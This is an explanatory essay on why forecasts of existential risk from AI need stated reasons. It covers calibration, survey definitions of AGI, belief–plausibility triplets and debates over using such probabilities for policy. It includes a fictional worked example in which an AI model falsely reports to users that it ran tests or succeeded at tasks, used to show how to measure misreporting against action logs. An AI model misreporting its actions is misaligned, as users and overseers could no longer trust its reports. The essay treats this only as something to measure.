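# Giving explicit reasons for contested forecasts about advanced AI risk

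## Why a forecast about AI risk needs stated reasons

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often express their worry as a probability, such as the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 2100. This is a contested forecast, meaning that informed people give very different probabilities and no outcome will settle the matter soon.

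Two people who have read widely on AI risk might put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and 0.1%. Someone who sees only these numbers can't tell why they differ by a factor of 200. The two may disagree about whether AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will exist by 2100, whether anyone could control it, or what counts as a catastrophe. One may also know something the other doesn't. Averaging the forecasts doesn't help much, because the ordinary mean is about 10% while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.4%, and choosing between them requires some idea of how each person arrived at their number.

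### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability, which expresses how strongly the forecaster expects the claim to come true. Some people object that a one-off event, such as AI destroying humanity, has no probability. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A forecast's rationale is the written reasons given for it. It often starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases.

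Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the claims they put at 70% come true. The Brier score is a broader measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven. Each wet day adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each dry day (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25 whatever the weather. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores only slightly better, because giving the same probability every day does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

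The best-known records come from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in it, the Good Judgment Project, gave the name superforecasters to the generalists with the best scores. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which suggests that luck explains only part of their success. AI Impacts also gives a sense of scale. Someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time would have landed around the middle of the field, with a score of 0.16, and someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time would have come close to the best superforecasters, at about 0.07. (AI Impacts adds up the error on both outcomes, which doubles every score; these are the halved figures.)

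### What a track record can vouch for

A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year, and anyone can check each one against the outcome within days. If it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, a listener can plan around tomorrow's forecast without knowing any meteorology.

The forecast for 2100 can be checked against only one outcome, decades from now. If there has been no catastrophe by then, the person who said 0.1% will have given that outcome a 99.9% chance, and the person who said 20% will have given it an 80% chance. The outcome would therefore be very weak evidence for the lower number, favouring it by only about 1.25 to 1. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts.

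A forecaster's record on other questions can only partly make up for the missing outcome. Very small probabilities are especially hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred separate events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the record favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. Forecasts about AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus also scored worse than its forecasts overall, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.11 for all questions, according to figures cited in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (Schwarz and colleagues, 2024). An article in Lawfare notes that traditional techniques lose accuracy once questions reach several years ahead, and that unprecedented events may have no base rate to start from. How fast accuracy declines over decades is an open question. A review for the grantmaker Open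 Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing old failures.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Drawing on that paper, Ben Landau-Taylor of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis writes that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) are "a very long way" from meeting the criteria that make combined forecasts useful. He cites his own earlier piece in a March 2024 essay, "Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning".

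Karger and colleagues are more hopeful about the same difficulty. They propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict the judgments of another team of proven forecasters, which gives feedback within days even on a question about 2100. They concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They also point out that better scoring of probabilities would not show whether a forecaster was right for the wrong reasons, or was wrong about an event but understood what drives it. Finding that out requires looking at the forecaster's reasons.

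### What stated reasons add

The *Rationale-Shaped Hole* essay argues that the most prominent forecasts hardly ever come with reasons that a reader could examine. In March 2024 the forecasting company Good Judgment published the views of 50 superforecasters on the origin of Covid-19. According to the report, they had drawn on base rates, scientific evidence, geopolitical context and the views of intelligence agencies, but it gave no details of any of these. The same month Google DeepMind published forecasts about dangerous AI capabilities. The forecasters disagreed substantially, and the paper listed a few points of dispute without giving any complete argument.

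Schwarz blames the incentives of forecasting tournaments. A tournament needs 30 to 50 questions to separate skill from luck, and it rewards only the numerical forecasts. He once spent half a day on a question he thought was easy, about how the US Supreme Court would rule in a free-speech case, and his models were still improving when he stopped. Nobody can spend that long on every question, so the best strategy is to get each answer roughly right and move on. Whatever the forecaster learned usually stays in private notes.

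He divides a rationale into facts, reasons and models. For facts, he wants forecasters to list the ones that the forecast depends on and link each to its primary source. By reasons he means argument in prose, and he would like people with opposing views to write it together, so that the reader gets the result of the debate without having to read all of it. His example is a contest that Scott Alexander ran in 2019, in which pairs of opponents jointly summarized the evidence on controversial questions. By Schwarz's count, four of eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. Models contain numbers that a reader can change to see how the conclusion changes.

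In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people who forecast ruin from AGI offered "a lot of vertically stacked arguments", and that if the danger was really 99%, or even 30%, someone ought to be able to model its basic mechanics. Schwarz agrees with the demand and replies that such models exist. One example is an estimate by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who used base rates of past technological disruption to put a 30% chance on AI going through a "large and robust" discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year if it does. Two others, by Tom Davidson and David Roodman, concern the growth of AI capabilities and of the economy. These three models answer Cowen only in part, since someone could accept them all and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Schwarz also lists Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument, which does extend to existential catastrophe.

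If the two forecasters write their reasons down, the third person can check them. For example, if the person at 20% relies on a trend in computing power, a reader can look up the data. A reader can also correct one part of a forecast and keep the rest. Someone who thinks Sempere chose the wrong past technologies can substitute others and work out a new figure. Parts of a rationale can also be reused. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, researched how often technology firms lose antitrust suits to forecast one case against Apple, and that research can inform forecasts of similar cases. Finally, stated reasons show what would change a forecast. If the person at 0.1% relies mainly on the belief that people would notice dangerous behaviour early and stop it, then evidence about detection is relevant to the forecast, while news about computing power may not be.

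Readers also need the reasons behind forecasts to know how to combine them, because the same numbers can justify different answers. In a reply to the essay, a FutureSearch employee describes a president whose advisers each put the chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain place at about 70%. If the advisers all read the same few reports, 70% may be the best answer, but if their sources are independent, the answer should be higher. Starting from even odds, two independent sources that each justify 70% together justify about 84%.

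Schwarz has a commercial interest here, since FutureSearch builds a forecasting system around reasons and models, and some of his claims are guesses. He bets that the superforecasters and AI-risk experts in a recent joint project would have disagreed less if they had used the existing models, which is plausible, but he offers no test of it. Arithmetic can also make a weak assumption look firmer than it is, and Schwarz quotes a warning from Molly Hickman, a forecaster who otherwise recommends models, against "clever models that minimize the role of judgment".

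### What a number can do alone

The most direct criticism of the essay came in a reply that called its notion of a rationale nebulous and objected that rationales take time to write and read. Sometimes people want to defer to a source with a good record, as most do with weather forecasts. Even without a record, the reply argued, a bare number shows what people believe and lets others notice when that belief shifts. Many people who would not defer to Metaculus on the arrival of AGI still learned something from how far its forecast had moved. A large gap between two bare numbers also shows where it would be worth discussing reasons.

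The reply also drew a comparison with election forecasts, which did not persuade Schwarz. He answered that a campaign needs a model of how voters behave to decide where to spend its next advertising dollar, but most other people prepare for every outcome whatever the odds. He did accept the point about shifts. Ezra Karger makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying that forecasts recorded today will let researchers track how beliefs about these risks change.

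For AI risk, the argument from deference is the weakest of these because it requires a track record, which forecasts for 2100 cannot have. The arguments from shifts and from disagreements need no track record and hold up well. Giving a number is also more honest than writing vaguely. A commenter on *Against AGI Timelines*, an essay against trying to predict when AGI will arrive, argues that people may reasonably state probabilities even with very little evidence, since there is no default forecast that others should hold until it is proved wrong. But this argument defends a forecast of 20% as well as it defends one of 0.1%, so it doesn't help a listener choose between them.

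The critical reply also suggested that some of the demand for reasons comes from distrust of the numbers. Decision-makers suspect that forecasters are making figures up, and a long rationale, especially one written by an AI system, may only give them something new to suspect. Schwarz granted that distrust plays some part, but said that in his experience senior people often glance at a chart showing good calibration, nod, and then ask how they are supposed to use the forecast.

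Another commenter worried that the people who best understand how AGI might arrive may keep quiet, because they fear speeding it up or want to build it first. Schwarz thought this was less true than three years earlier, now that so many people without a stake discuss the subject. But if the commenter is even partly right, the published rationales are a skewed sample of the reasons people have.

### Three different aims

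Much of this argument mixes together three possible purposes for writing reasons down. One is to improve one's own forecast. A rationale written for that purpose need not be public, and the test is whether the forecaster's scores improve. Hickman makes this kind of case for building models. She thinks it is nearly always worth the effort, because splitting up questions and putting numbers on the parts is good practice.

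Another aim of giving reasons is to inform readers, which a rationale can do even if it doesn't make its writer more accurate. A reader may have no forecast yet and may care more about what to do than about the exact probability. A commenter who studies how professionals make decisions told Schwarz that experts rely much more on explanations than on probabilities. He cited Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister during the pandemic, who reportedly found explanations of how the disease was spreading more useful than forecasts of case numbers.

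The last is to bring opponents closer together, and the test is whether the gap between their forecasts shrinks. A smaller gap can come from one side talking the other into a mistake. Karger and colleagues therefore propose to measure a rationale by what it does to its readers' accuracy. For each reader they take the squared error before reading, subtract the squared error after reading, and average the differences:

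Persuasiveness = average of [(p − y)² − (p′ − y)²]

Here p is the reader's probability before seeing the rationale, p′ the probability afterwards, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. If a reader moves from 20% to 40% and the event happens, the rationale scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If the event does not happen, it scores 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, even though it moved the reader as far. The formula needs an outcome, so it can score rationales for questions about the next few years but not yet for questions about 2100.

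Opponents have barely changed each other's views on existential risk itself. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters explained their forecasts to each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and neither group materially changed the other's views. In the later joint project that Schwarz discusses, the sceptical superforecasters went from 0.1% to 0.12%. He suspects that they already knew their opponents' arguments and had found them unconvincing. If so, we can infer little from this small change about how the same arguments would affect a reader new to them.

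## Stating the claim, the probability and the strength of the evidence

Two people who give different probabilities disagree only if they are forecasting the same event. A complete forecast therefore states the outcome, the date by which it must happen, any conditions, and the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for judging whether the outcome happened. It also includes the probability and some indication of how strong the evidence is. "There's a 20% chance that AI destroys us" gives a probability and a vague outcome, but no date, conditions, resolution criteria or indication of the strength of the evidence.

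### Turning a worry into a claim

"Advanced AIs will deceive people" is too vague to forecast. One person might call it true already because chatbots tell people false things, while another might not call it true until an AI system has hidden a plan from its makers for years. Deceiving also usually implies intent, and people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions and how to tell.

Later sections return to this example claim: a named developer's newest model will misreport its own actions to users more often at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026. The claim and all the numbers attached to it are fictional. It refers to misreporting rather than deception because an observer can check for misreporting. If a model tells a user that it ran a test, and the log of its actions contains no such test, it misreported its actions, whatever it intended.

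The forecaster still has to choose the model, the setting, the measure and the judge. A developer may sell several models at once and keep a stronger one for internal use, so the claim could cover the newest general-purpose model that any paying customer can use on 31 December, with its default settings. The setting is a computer on which the model attempts 1,000 programming and office tasks. Some of the tasks are impossible as described, because a model can falsely report success only when it has failed. The measure is the share of tasks for which the model's final report contains at least one false statement about what it did. Omissions don't count, which makes judging easier but misses some misleading reports. Two people at an outside organisation compare each report with the log, without knowing which model wrote it, and a third person settles disagreements.

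"More often" needs a threshold too. If a model misreports its actions on 6% of all such tasks, the share measured on a random sample of 1,000 will typically be off by about 0.75 percentage points, so two models with the same true rate would often measure a point apart. The claim counts as true only if the 2028 share is at least two points higher, and it is void if the developer no longer sells a model at the end of 2028.

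The two years' figures are comparable only if the evaluation stays the same, and evaluators may have good reasons to change it. Suppose that 80% of the tasks in 2026 are short and 20% are long, and that the 2026 model misreports its actions on 4% of the short tasks and 14% of the long ones. Its overall share is 6%. By 2028 customers are giving models longer jobs, so the evaluator switches to one-third short tasks and two-thirds long ones. The 2028 model misreports on 3% of the short tasks and 12% of the long ones. It has improved on both kinds, but its overall share is 9%, so anyone comparing the two overall figures would judge the claim true. The claim is false if both models are compared on the same mix of tasks. On the 2026 mix, the new model's share would be 4.8%, compared with 6% for the old one, and on the 2028 mix the old model's share would be 10.7%, compared with 9% for the new one.

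The resolution criteria can prevent this by requiring the organisation to keep the 2026 tasks private and give them to the 2028 model. If the tasks have leaked into training data by then, the organisation should run both models on a new set, which requires the developer to keep the 2026 model available. If neither comparison is possible, the claim is void.

### How definitions move forecasts

Surveys show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues about two milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is achieved when the same is true of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later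 than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in every round, the researchers forecast full automation decades later.

| Answers collected | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest figures, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. According to Portfolio, the survey team says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though the definitions and how the questions were asked may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That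 requirement would explain a later date, but the question put to the researchers, reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". They had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind.

So two people can cite the same survey, one saying that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2042 and the other saying 2098. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests quoting a range for the two milestones together, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, half of whom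 expected high-level machine intelligence, defined the same way, by 2030.

"Artificial general intelligence" has an even wider range of meanings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding standard, defining it as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave 2050 as the arrival date, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Someone who accepted both the 80% probability and the 2050 date would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, not 50%.

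In late July 2026, Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. Another Metaculus question, whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, stood at 96% when the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor discussed it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They agreed with the 96% because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought too weak to mean much for policy. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small October 2026 poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists. The pollsters had described AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

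A forecast can define its outcome carefully and still mislead if the probability it reports is for something else. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a "rapid progress" scenario a 23% chance by 2030. According to a correction in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the experts had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would say this scenario best matched events. These are different quantities. If everyone were sure that exactly 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, they would give zero probability to most panelists choosing it.

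The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. In the existential-risk tournament, the superforecasters' median probability by 2100 was 0.38% for AI causing human extinction and 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For AI specialists, the figures were 3% and 12%. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a far lower threshold of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause) or comparable harm. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that their 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to be catastrophic if nobody takes extra precautions. With cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%.

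### Randomness and ignorance

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the probability at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said too little is known to give any probability.

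*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to record it. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance. If you have seen a star on one side of a six-sided die and nothing on two others, and the other three sides are hidden, the roll is random, but you also don't know what half the sides look like.

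He gets three numbers from this die. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side certainly has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides certainly have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. A probability estimate might be 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is the ignorance.

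Belief in an outcome and belief in its opposite need not add up to 100%. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, since the 20% chance that she is unreliable is not evidence of who did it.

He writes an expert's view of catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. In this notation

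Belief = C  
Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N  
Probability = C / (C + N)

and the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn applies this to the joint project between people worried about AI and sceptics, in which the worried group gave a 25% chance of catastrophe. (He describes the outcome as existential catastrophe in one place and extinction in another.) The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] yields 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25%, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also yields 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%. An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, and the plausibility of catastrophe is only 0.25, while an expert who gives the second claims to know almost nothing, and the plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell how much the expert claims to know.

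The sceptics' 0.1% and the worried group's 25% might even reflect the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both would have a belief of 0.0005. They would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against the risk occurring.

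### Combining experts' triplets

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. An analyst combining their judgments must first decide how to treat the other 85% and 80%. If the analyst treats all of it as ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Each expert adds some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the plausibility is 1.

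If instead each expert assigns all the remaining weight to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies the entries pairwise. Agreement on catastrophe gets weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and agreement on no catastrophe gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Dempster's result matches the Bayesian result for two independent assessments.

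An analyst who also doubts the experts can treat each one as 30% reliable by multiplying C and N by 0.3 and assigning the remainder to ignorance, so that [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
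| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each entry, so the result falls between the two experts' estimates.

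The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a combined belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on choices that can't be settled from the experts' numbers. Lohn acknowledges that varied and sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming. For example, one expert may be 99% certain of extinction and another 99% certain that nothing terrible will happen, while each assigns the remaining 1% to permanent loss of control. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they conflict, so their combined belief in permanent loss of control is 100%, even though both thought it very unlikely.

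Lohn also concedes that experts would be guessing at belief and plausibility, just as they guess at probabilities, but with less practice. His main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy. The two extra questions seem worthwhile for that purpose, and a policymaker can ask them without adopting any of the combination rules.

### What a Bayesian would answer

A Bayesian represents every kind of uncertainty with probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. A Bayesian would give one number for the die, but would need an assumption about the hidden sides. If each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, the chance of rolling a star is (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 6, or about 42%. If the Bayesian starts by treating every frequency of stars as equally likely, then seeing one star on three sides makes a star on each hidden side 40% likely, and the chance of rolling a star is about 37%.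 Lohn's figure of 1/3 depends on the assumption that stars are exactly as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones.

An expert who claims near-total ignorance is a harder case for Lohn's formula. Lohn notes that from a Bayesian point of view ignorance is effectively a 50% starting probability. A Bayesian who read [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] that way would split the ignorance evenly and get 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn's formula gives 25% because it leaves ignorance out, so a tiny amount of evidence counts for as much as a large amount with the same balance. An expert at [0.001, 0, 0.999], with almost no evidence, would have to give catastrophe a probability of 100%.

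Ignorance still matters for the Bayesian because it affects how far new evidence would move the probability. With the 37% answer, turning over one hidden side would raise the chance of rolling a star to 50% if that side has a star, and lower it to 28% if it is blank. For a die with all six sides visible and two stars, the answer is 33% and there are no hidden sides to turn over. A forecaster can therefore convey the strength of the evidence by giving a single probability and adding how much it would move after, say, another year of research.

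A single number also helps with decisions. Someone deciding whether to take a bet on the star at a price of 40% can use an answer of 37%, but a range from 17% to 67% doesn't settle the decision. People who prefer ranges reply that a single number is falsely precise when nothing similar has happened before. A commenter on *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* wants wider ranges for events with less precedent, and accepts that this may mean refusing to name a median. The computer scientist Judea Pearl takes a middle position. He often criticizes belief and plausibility, but Lohn quotes him as saying that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

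### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence about extinction from AI is too weak to support any probability that a government should use. They don't object to such forecasts as research or for companies' private decisions. But they argue that when a government restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification they can examine. In their view, a forecaster could try to provide one through induction, deduction or personal judgement, and all three fail.

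Induction starts from comparable past cases. Insurers use the accident records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

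Deduction requires a trustworthy model, and asteroids are one of the few existential risks that have one. Scientists have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate roughly what size would cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalents for AI are models that estimate how much computing power AGI needs by comparison with the human brain. The authors call the assumptions behind these models far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the models don't address loss of control.

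The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, which varies widely. In the existential-risk tournament, the 75th-percentile AI expert gave a 12% chance of extinction, at least a hundred times what the 25th-percentile superforecaster gave. Narayanan and Kapoor read the rationales and found mostly ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

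They also argue that track records can't show who overestimates small risks. Imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. The number is so large because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and luck on the rest hides the difference. If the questions covered only rare events, the earlier comparison of 0.1% and 1% forecasts would favour 0.1% by about 20 to 1 after 330 events had all failed to happen, so track records can in principle reveal such errors. Their separate doubt about whether someone who is good at estimating other rare events is also good at estimating AI extinction still stands.

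They suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. Much of their conclusion depends on this principle, which is political rather than a finding about forecasts. A commenter on the essay asked how the authors could consider the forecasts so unreliable and still say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk.

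Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" of the risk. Hickman (2024), a technical product manager at Metaculus writing in a personal capacity, replied a month later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asking what range they meant. She argues that they too have a view of how likely disaster is, and that words like "negligible" hide it because readers interpret them very differently.

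Hickman denies that forecasting needs an obvious set of comparable cases. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while press commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters updating on news, but the news was about troops already near a border, and the outcome was known within weeks. Hickman also suggests trusting people who have been right about the pace of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can build a useful record, but they disagree with her about whether that record also supports forecasts of extinction.

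In another of her examples, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs to 10.2%. She means to show that the size of each update reveals what the person expected. But the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies an initial risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The error supports her case in a way, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely" instead of numbers.

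Policymakers need to know what a policy would change, but another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a single P(doom) leaves unclear which policies the forecaster assumed, a problem neither side addresses. An asteroid forecast can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, but AI exists only because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making a product that works. A forecaster can give one probability with a particular policy and one without it, as the experts in the MIT study did with precautions, so the commenter went too far in concluding that the whole approach is useless. However, the difference between the two probabilities will be as uncertain as the probabilities themselves.

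Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing, and they praise the tournament for providing such an explanation. Their argument is a strong objection to quoting a survey average to justify a law, but a weaker reason to ignore probabilities altogether, because leaving AI developers alone also depends on a judgment about how large the risk is.

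### Showing how a conclusion was reached

That kind of explanation is usually called reasoning transparency, a term from Open Philanthropy. In *Reasoning transparency*, Muehlhauser (2017) advises writers to open with their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most to them, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. The aim is to help readers decide how much to change their minds. He bases this advice on experience and cites no test of whether it works.

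Writers can easily forget to say which considerations mattered most. Muehlhauser criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusion most. A reader who doesn't know this might spend hours checking a study that had no effect on the conclusion.

The support for a claim can range from a careful study of the data to a vague impression from conversations, and a few words are often enough to tell the reader which it is. Muehlhauser likes the phrase "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In a report on insomnia, he claimed to have found nearly all the relevant reviews and added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five of a specified kind. For a table on animal consciousness, he explained that he had first chosen the probabilities by intuition and filled in the factors behind them afterwards. Without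 that explanation, readers might have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the factors.

Muehlhauser also quotes an Open Philanthropy judgement that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". This conveys roughly what Lohn wants from a triplet, in ordinary words. Full documentation takes a lot of work, though. The charity evaluator GiveWell's review of a malaria charity has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far.

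For the example claim, a fictional forecaster might give a 35% chance that the 2028 model's share of misreports will be at least two points higher on the same tasks. She could say she bases this estimate mostly on expecting the developer to train its models to report failures honestly. She could add that she has read two of the developer's published evaluations closely but only skimmed the research on such training. In Lohn's notation, her view might be [0.07, 0.13, 0.8]. She could also say one more year of results on the same tasks might move her estimate to anywhere between 15% and 60%.

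## Writing down the reasons for and against

Explaining a probability makes it easier for other people to judge. Whether it also improves the forecaster's own calibration seems to depend on which reasons she writes down. In the best-known experiments, people's calibration improved when they wrote a reason against an answer they had already chosen, but not when they wrote a reason for it. Only some later experiments have reproduced that benefit, and in a few studies analysing reasons made people's judgments worse.

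### Reasons for and against a quiz answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) examines why people are overconfident. Earlier studies had found that people who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right only about 75% of the time, and that people who claimed to be certain were wrong about 20% of the time. One possibility was that people weigh the evidence sensibly but choose too high a number to express how sure they feel. Training with feedback improved calibration, with almost all of the improvement coming after the first session, which suggests that people had learned to lower their numbers. But the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different content. The other possibility was that people rely on evidence for the answer they favour and neglect the rest.

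The first experiment used 73 paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon. Each volunteer answered ten general-knowledge questions by choosing one of two answers and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. One question was whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten more questions of similar difficulty, the volunteers first filled in a two-by-two table with every reason they could find for and against each answer. They could include vague memories and gut feelings, as long as their wording showed how sure they were. They then rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7 before choosing an answer and giving a probability. They spent about three minutes on each question.

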